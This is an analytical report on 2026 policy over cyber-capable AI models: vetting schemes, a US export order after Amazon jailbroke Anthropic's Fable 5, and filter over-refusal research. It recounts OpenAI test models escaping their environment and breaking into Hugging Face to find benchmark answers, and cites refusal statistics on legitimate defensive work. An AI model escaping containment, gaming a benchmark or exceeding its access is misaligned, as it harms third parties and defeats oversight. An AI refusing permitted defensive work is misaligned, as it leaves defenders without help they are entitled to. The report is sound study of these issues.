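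The developers accept only organisations because an organisation can promise background checks and company-controlled devices in a way that a person working from home cannot. But this rule excludes the lone defenders Grooten wrote about in 2017, even those with better records than firms that qualify.

Small firms can qualify for access, but they have to provide more evidence. A testing firm without an accreditation or a credited discovery needs at least two certified testers, business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent client work. A firm registered for less than a year fails this test, however good its staff are. Other small businesses mostly buy security from suppliers, so they depend on what those suppliers can offer.

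Anthropic's tiers cover a member's own systems, and those suppliers need further approval for each service or product that uses the model for clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed. In a "constrained" product, the customer uses a tool built on the model but cannot prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic began accepting applications for constrained products only after the October relaunch, and only for defensive work. It does not yet allow products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

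OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members to resell access or build it into products. In June it created a separate partner scheme that let security vendors use GPT-5.5 with vetted access in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI widened the scheme in August. Vendors outside the scheme have to compete with partners whose products contain a better model.

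Foreign defenders' access has depended on the American government as well as on the developers. In late June OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of partners in the United States, at the American government's request, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Access abroad later widened, and in September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government for defending civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. By November national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland also had access. Governments allied with the United States, and large organisations in their countries, were therefore better placed to get access than small companies in countries with no such arrangement.

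### The critics and the developers' reply

The dates partly support Jaya Baloo's complaint that limits on AI models mainly delay defenders. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and independent researchers could not apply for direct access to a Mythos model until October. For those six months, most of the world's defenders had only public models or weaker models with reduced safeguards. But attackers without an account at a Glasswing member also had no access to Mythos. Whether defenders lost more than attackers depends on how good the attackers' substitutes were, which can't be judged from the length of the delay.

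The developers' main answer is that many defenders do not need direct access to the model. Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only suggested patches has much less opportunity to do this. From 21 August, Anthropic's business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through its Claude Security product. For each flaw, the product reports the category, the severity, the model's confidence and a suggested fix, which a person has to approve.

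This kind of scan is probably the best option for a hospital or a water company, which wants its software repaired and has no use for exploits. It works less well for incident responders, who ask new questions as an investigation develops. Customers also have to rely on the severity rating, because the scan does not supply an exploit that would prove the danger. A thief might also try to scan stolen source code. Anthropic limits the product to code the customer owns, but a customer's claim of ownership is hard to check.

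The developers also fund access. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, after giving $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Both respond to the cost problem that Withers identified, but they do not help applicants who fail the eligibility check.

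### Mistakes in both directions

A vetting scheme can admit the wrong people or exclude legitimate users. AI Law Wiki relays a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos. This is weak evidence, since the wiki is a secondary source and Anthropic's descriptions of its access programmes do not mention such an incident. If it happened, the harm would depend on what the group did before Anthropic noticed, because closing an account ends access to a hosted model but leaves the intruders with any exploits they have already made.

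The evidence that approved users lost access is stronger, because several of them described it themselves. Around 19 August 2026, people who had passed OpenAI's checks found that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. One user wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had passed on 11 August and used the model normally until their access stopped. Another reported receiving no notice of any change.

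Another user reported in the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that a technical fault had ended their Blue access after more than a month. By this account, OpenAI's support staff confirmed the fault, and OpenAI asked for a new verification because of it. The user was found ineligible in the new check, and the staff said they could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result.

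The forum posts do not show how many people lost access or how many regained it. OpenAI does not publish its reasons, so the new check may have been right about some of them. But if it was wrong about the user who failed, that user had little recourse, because staff called the result "definitive". Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, though it can also narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A security team that relies daily on one of these models therefore needs a second tool ready, while an attacker using an open-weight model does not have this problem.

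## The June 2026 US export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Under vetting schemes, AI developers decide who may use their strongest models. In June 2026 the US government made that decision for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Commerce Department letter of 12 June, three days after their release, led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to block access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

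### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold officials set with classified tests. Developers in the scheme can give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate.

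The order's section on new models states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing them. That sentence limits only that section, so Commerce kept its existing export powers, and it used them ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing. In the weeks before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had announced its plans to the government several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon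 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the jailbreak was narrow. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

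Anthropic received the letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence for any foreign national anywhere to access the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a few mistakes could have led to prosecution, so it also cut off Americans, whom the order still allowed to use the models.

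### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He therefore gave Anthropic no evidence of the danger.

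David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account from the government's side. He wrote on 13 June that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had then acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. He denied that the directive was linked to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms allowing its models to be used for all lawful purposes.

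Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. According to New Kerala (2026), he said the company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so a jailbreak giving access to it had to be serious. Anthropic does describe Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5 is the same model with filters, and Amazon had reported a way past them two days after release. Officials had to decide before anyone knew how much further the bypass could go.

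Officials may also have thought that attackers were already using the bypass. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used it, though Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company, which already barred use of its products from China.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, instead emphasized that the letter followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He referred questions about such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. He also said that letters of this kind do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.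 Commerce could therefore act within a day, but no other department had to check whether the order would harm defenders more than attackers.

### What Amazon found and what other models could do

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said on 12 June that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration of the technique were few, minor and already known.

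Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic named could also write the one exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku models are small and cheap, so an attacker would not have needed Fable 5 for this work.

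Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted its product back on the market. It did not publish the prompts or say how many attempts each model needed. But others could check part of the claim, since anyone can buy access to GPT-5.5. Security leaders outside Anthropic also said much the same about other models. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and a later, tighter version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI, which Kessler named as the source of the government's assessments, thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the order.

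Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what normal defenders ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

Anthropic says a bypass of Fable's classifiers can be real and still do little harm, because they block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, in addition to clearly dangerous and ambiguous ones. A *minor* jailbreak gets something out of this margin, a *narrow harmful* one gets a particular dangerous answer, and a *universal* one opens up a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

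The tests support that classification for the answers Amazon obtained. They are much weaker evidence of what else the technique might have produced, because Anthropic ran other models on the same tasks and did not report running the jailbroken Fable 5 on harder ones. The vulnerabilities were also already known, so the results are a weak guide to how any of these models would do on unknown ones. An official could therefore accept every result and still worry about the next bypass, though, as Anthropic pointed out, that worry applies to every strong model on sale. The worry would have been no smaller if Amazon had found nothing.

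### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter and cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS tell a company that an export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

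The first provision concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing military misuse, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. Commerce could answer that spies hide their nationality when they sign up, so a rule limited to Chinese and Russian customers would be easy to evade. But spies could also pose as Americans, and the letter did nothing to prevent that.

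It is also unclear what Commerce was controlling. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities, of which the model's weights fit export law best, since anyone who has them can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would apply only to the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

Commerce might instead have been controlling the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for building attack software could qualify. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help make. This theory is also hard to reconcile with BIS's 2021 rule, which exempts exploit information sent to private recipients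 in most countries or sent to get a flaw fixed. The June letter had no such exemptions.

Rozenshtein's third possibility is that using the model is itself the export. This reading would justify the whole order, but BIS's past positions count against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS treated remote use of software as outside the rules if the user received no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it said that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

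Commerce's best reply is still the risk of *distillation*, in which rivals train models on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing this to *object code*, the form of a program that a machine runs. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter more than the possibility of recovering source code.

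Members of Congress had also been acting as if the law had a gap. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 to let the government control remote use of American technology. The Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) reports that the senators who introduced a matching bill said existing law does not explicitly address such use. Legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, so the bills do not prove that the gap existed.

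The January 2025 entry on model weights was still formally in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but it would not have helped Commerce much either. Mayer Brown notes that the entry covered weights, not models, and Fable 5's customers never received the weights.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported, and argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on the order, so Commerce can make the same argument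 again.

### The security leaders' letter

On 14 June, security executives and practitioners published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatories the next day, and Reuters soon reported more than 80. They included Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook; Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos; Sandra McLeod, the head of security at Zoom; and security leaders from Nvidia and Adobe.

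They conceded that Anthropic's models were "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits" but said other models could do this too, naming GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and Kimi. They argued that any assistant for writing secure code must be able to recognise insecure code, so a government that treats this ability as a weapon would have to object to all such assistants. They also warned that the order created market uncertainty and put American leadership in AI at risk.

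They asked the government to lift the controls and to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks in future. The second demand would have changed more, because an open process would have required officials to say what Fable 5 could do that other models could not. Outsiders could then have repeated the comparison before the shutdown instead of two weeks after it.

The letter's signatories wrote that the order pulled "the best capabilities away from defenders", but also that equivalent capabilities were available elsewhere. If other models were just as good, defenders had lost little, but if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were better, an attacker with a working jailbreak would have gained from them. Both claims can be true if other models match what Amazon got out of Fable 5 but not what defenders legitimately got out of the two models, and if the safeguards kept those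 additional capabilities from attackers. The argument therefore depends on the strength of the safeguards, which the government doubted.

William Wright, who runs the security firm Closed Door Security and did not sign, told Poireault that the reaction suggested the worries about jailbreaks were real. He still thought a sudden ban was the wrong response because it caused chaos for critical industries that had access to the models.

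### The exemption of 26 June

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that the annex listed more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not mention Fable 5.

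Unlike the exemptions of 2017 and 2021, Lutnick's applied to named organisations. The Wassenaar members had exempted activities, whoever carried them out. Lutnick's method was quick, and it was hard to abuse because Anthropic already held the list and an impostor could not falsely claim to be on it. But a security firm left off the annex could not qualify by meeting set conditions and had no published way to ask to be added. It could only apply for a licence.

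The table shows how long each group went without the models.

| Group | Model lost on 12 June | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| American organisations in the annex | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Both | Mythos 5 from 26 June; Fable 5 after the controls ended on 30 June |
| Other Glasswing members with Mythos 5, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | Later; Anthropic was still arranging it with the government on 30 June |
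| General public, in the United States and abroad | Fable 5 | 1 July |

### What the 18 days cost each side

Nobody appears to have measured how the shutdown affected defenders or attackers. Anthropic's account of 30 June gives no figures for security work that stopped or vulnerabilities that went unreported. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the order "ended up hurting cyber defenders" but gives no measurements either. The government has not publicly identified an attack that the order prevented.

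Measurement would be difficult even with full records, because the models had been on sale for only three days, which is too short to show how many flaws defenders would normally have found with them.

Anthropic's other models and GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout. Few security teams can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and its filters already blocked much security work, which many users had complained about. The main loss for security teams was probably help with ordinary programming, including writing patches.

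Members of Glasswing lost more, because Mythos 5 was the strongest tool for finding vulnerabilities and they had it with fewer filters. Eighteen days is 5 to 10 percent of the six-to-twelve-month head start that Anthropic had estimated. The real loss was probably smaller, since the order did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview, which members could presumably go back to using.

Attackers lost access to Fable 5 too. If Anthropic's tests are right, they could use a cheaper model to do what Amazon had done, so losing that technique barely affected them. The shutdown would have hurt them only if somebody had found, or was about to find, a much more serious jailbreak. Outsiders had no access to Mythos 5, so the ban on it affected almost only defenders Anthropic had already vetted, although the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards. The letter would have been easier to defend if it had covered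 only Fable 5.

On this evidence, defenders probably lost more than attackers, but neither side lost much in 18 days. The greater harm may be to trust. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and politicians in France called for AI that a foreign government could not shut off. Security teams abroad now have a reason not to build their work around the strongest American model, even when they can get it.

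Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the episode could also make AI companies less open with the government about their models.

### The terms of the return

On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and withdrawn the controls, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Exporters no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

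Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". By that account, the government lifted the order in return for a filter that blocks work defenders do. CyberScoop, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, likewise expected Fable 5 to become even harder to use for defence.

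Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help drafting a voluntary industry standard. It asked for binding rules that would apply equally to every leading developer and give defenders certainty about access.

The company, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Developers and officials had lacked an agreed way to rate how serious Amazon's finding was. The draft has four criteria, and the last column applies them to that finding, based on the parties' public statements.

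| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes users well beyond what existing tools and weaker models can do | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different attack tasks | Low by Anthropic's account; Amazon has not said |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Uncertain, since the flaws were minor |
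| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Possibly high, if Moussouris is right that the requests were ordinary |

In June Anthropic had not said how it would combine the four scores, and a mixed result like this one would depend on the weighting. The first criterion is the most useful for comparing attackers with defenders, because it covers what attackers could use instead. But the scale measures only the danger of a jailbreak, not what defenders lose when a developer or a government responds to one. It would not distinguish between two responses to the same jailbreak, even if one of them switched off the model for every hospital using it.

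### American rules in December 2026

No American rule currently requires a licence for a foreigner to use a hosted AI model. The June letter no longer applies, and the 2025 entry on model weights is gone.

The 19 November rule that removed the entry does cover remote access, but to computing power. BIS now requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Because the rule controls chip shipments, it does not need to treat remote use as an export. It also targets companies from particular countries, whereas the June letter applied equally to a Canadian nurse and a Chinese intelligence officer. BIS published the rule and invited comments for 60 days, although it took effect at once.

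For models, the government relies on the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. Kessler told the House hearing that more rules on releases would probably follow. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can therefore refuse to take part, but it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. One person familiar with the June decision had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

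Mayer Brown suggested that BIS set technical thresholds for worrying models and publish them in a temporary category of the control list, 0Y521, so that every developer would know in advance which models needed a licence. Such an entry could also include a licence exception for defenders, as the 2021 rule on intrusion tools does. A private letter includes one only if Commerce writes it in, which took two weeks in June.

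## Safety filters during the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Two weeks after Commerce withdrew its June order, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. The company couldn't use American AI models for the investigation because of the models' safety filters, not because of any export rule.

### The intrusion and the response

Over a weekend in mid-July, an AI agent got into Hugging Face's network through the system that processes datasets, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several groups of internal machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort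 security alerts, detected the break-in.

Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. To find the upper limit of that ability, it had reduced their refusals and run them without the classifiers that protect its public products. The models escaped the test environment and searched for the benchmark's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

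Responders needed to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the agent had done and in what order, which credentials it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. They first gave the log to leading commercial models over the internet. It was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked it. Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic's models were among those Hugging Face had tried.

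The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the attack data and the stolen credentials mentioned in it never left the company.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Others went further. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code. Forlini notes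 that Delangue's business depends on open models.

Sacks's argument is sound for the work Hugging Face wanted done, since GLM-5.2 did it. It does not cover tasks that the strongest American models can do and GLM-5.2 cannot, which are the tasks where a filter might deny attackers help they could not get elsewhere.

### Why the filter could not recognise a responder

A classifier assesses the text it receives, and an attack command in a responder's log is identical to the one the attacker typed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's (2026) account of the incident, a classifier trained to flag malicious content therefore refuses both people. The responder differs from the attacker in job, employer and authority over the machines, but the log doesn't include that information.

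Both the responder and an attacker could state these things. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues point out in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) that an AI agent cannot reliably verify that someone has permission to test a system. Linder, Segal and colleagues take the same view of intent in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave three leading models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for password files, copy them and wipe the activity logs. Only the opening words differed, but all three models refused one request and carried out the other.

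Linder and colleagues propose scoring a request on its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. The score would reflect five things: how much of an attack the request completes, how much harm that attack could do, how much skill the request supplies, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. This would make decisions more consistent, but it probably would not have helped Hugging Face, because thousands of live attack commands look dangerous on content alone. The researchers also concede that an attacker can split a job into small requests that each look harmless.

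AI developers can verify customers in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran programmes that relax their safety filters for approved customers, but a company that had not enrolled before a break-in had to apply during it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the incident. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, overstated the problem when she argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no leading provider offered legitimate responders a verified way past the filters.

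### The safety margin

Anthropic's cyber classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the risk of missing dangerous ones. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users, because it wanted to release the model's other abilities widely.

The rarer attackers are, the more legitimate requests a safety margin blocks for each attack it stops. Suppose a hosted model receives 100,000 security-related requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. The developer can choose a loose or a strict filter setting, with error rates invented here for illustration.

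| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Attackers' requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 999 of 99,900 (1%) | 9,990 of 99,900 (10%) |
| Attackers' share of all blocked requests | 8.3% | 1.0% |

The strict setting stops nine more of the attackers' requests than the loose one but blocks 8,991 more legitimate requests, about a thousand for each additional attacker request stopped. It may still be the better choice, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once under the loose setting and an 18% chance under the strict one. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals and developers close suspicious accounts, but a filter that misses one request in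 ten will not stop a persistent attacker for long.

Attackers' share of the blocked requests depends on the kind of request. If attackers sent one in ten of the requests for a finished exploit, rather than one in a thousand, they would account for slightly more than half of the requests blocked at the strict setting. A strict filter is therefore much easier to justify for exploit writing than for debugging, where nearly everyone it blocks is honest.

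An average also doesn't show how unevenly a filter affects defenders. If a filter wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate requests, a programmer checking a login form may never notice, while a responder pasting in attack commands may get nothing through. Loosening the threshold a little would help the programmer far more than the responder.

Anthropic's classifier change in June raised the number of false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say by how much. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, so most programmers who trigger a false alarm still get an answer, but a worse one.

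Developers can also reverse some of this loss. In August, Anthropic retuned Fable 5's biology filter, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. This figure does not show whether the filter now misses more harmful requests. But a drop that large suggests that many of the earlier switches came from a crude boundary between safe and harmful requests, and the same may be true of parts of the cyber filter.

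### How often models refuse legitimate security work

Researchers have measured refusals in several ways, and the results vary a great deal with the model and the wording.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 requests from defenders in an American competition where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening, which means tightening a computer's settings against attack (43.8%), and for malware analysis (34.3%). The models refused 18.9% of incident response requests.

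Campbell and colleagues found that models refused none of the students' requests for log analysis, the task Hugging Face could not get done. The students' requests shared little vocabulary with attacks, whereas Hugging Face's log recorded an attack. The same pattern held across all the requests in the study, with models refusing 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others.

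The models refused 21.8% of student requests that claimed authority with phrases such as "blue team" or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of requests without such phrases. When the researchers removed the claims from the first group but kept the tasks, refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as jailbreak attempts because attackers make them too.

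These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the models date from 2024 and the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a sample that people also checked, the search flagged 50% of answers as refusals, while the human judges flagged only 35%. Some developers would also not call all the requests harmless. For example, Llama refused a request for a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, which is useful both for training students and for breaking in.

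Another test, described in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), found no refusals in 400 runs in March 2026. Models from four providers attacked a deliberately weak system after the researchers told them it was an authorised penetration test. The software recorded 91 refusals by Claude, but all of them were messages that Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The result is encouraging for penetration testers but not for anyone relying on refusals to stop attacks, because a criminal can also claim to be authorised.

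Jones and colleagues tested whether a request's target, as well as its wording, affects how models respond. They built harmless dummy websites on their own machine but gave them the addresses of real organisations in government, health care, power and transport. Three of the eight models refused every task, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nova 2 Lite refused 99% and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 13%, which the researchers attributed to a general reluctance to refuse rather than better judgement.

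The researchers then planted vulnerable pages inside real organisations' websites, where an agent should stop. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused every dummy site, never refused. In 18 of 800 runs, a model examined the target first and then refused, as the researchers wanted. Models that judge a target by its address will turn away a defender whose test site looks real and help an attacker who disguises a real site as a test.

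*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test and the closest to what a security team would meet today. It gave ten models 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities and asked them, for each one, to explain the flaw, produce a demonstration that triggers it, and write an exploit that achieves an attacker's goal. Three security experts scored each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those needing less work to turn into a weapon. The researchers counted all explanations, and demonstrations scoring 1 or 2, as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

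Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, and also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The providers' filters, rather than the models themselves, caused 99.5% of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, either by blocking the request or by passing it to another model.

Saebo and colleagues also scored how well each model separated safe requests from risky ones, with 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that refuses everything. The best closed model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. A rule that allowed every explanation and refused every demonstration and exploit would have scored 0.733, and GPT-6 Astra nearly followed this rule. Its filter sorted requests by type of task, much as OpenAI's two Daybreak tiers do, rather than by how dangerous each request was. It would therefore usually refuse a researcher who needs a harmless demonstration to convince a vendor.

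People also find the finer judgement hard. Even with thorough instructions, pairs of the experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky only 82% of the time.

Saebo and colleagues then gave five of the models a reason for the request, for example that the user worked on a security engineering team or was testing a client's systems. Three models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 became less helpful to honest users, assisting with between 37.0% and 50.7% of safe requests, depending on the reason, down from 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, as few as 20.8%, down from 54.5%, so dishonest users could get more help by claiming a role.

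The three open-weight models refused at most 10 of the 1,290 requests. On the tasks the researchers could check, the models completed 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. An attacker blocked by a hosted model's filter can therefore get a good deal of help with known vulnerabilities from open-weight models, and so can a defender who has the hardware to run them.

### What one incident can establish

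The agent that broke into Hugging Face ran without safety filters because its developer had turned them off for a test. In its disclosure, Hugging Face supposed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one, and described an asymmetry in which filters restricted the defender but not the attacker. The asymmetry was real during the incident, but the case does not show a criminal bypassing a filter. A criminal also could not have used the unreleased prototype that, according to OpenAI's later technical report, carried out most of the attack.

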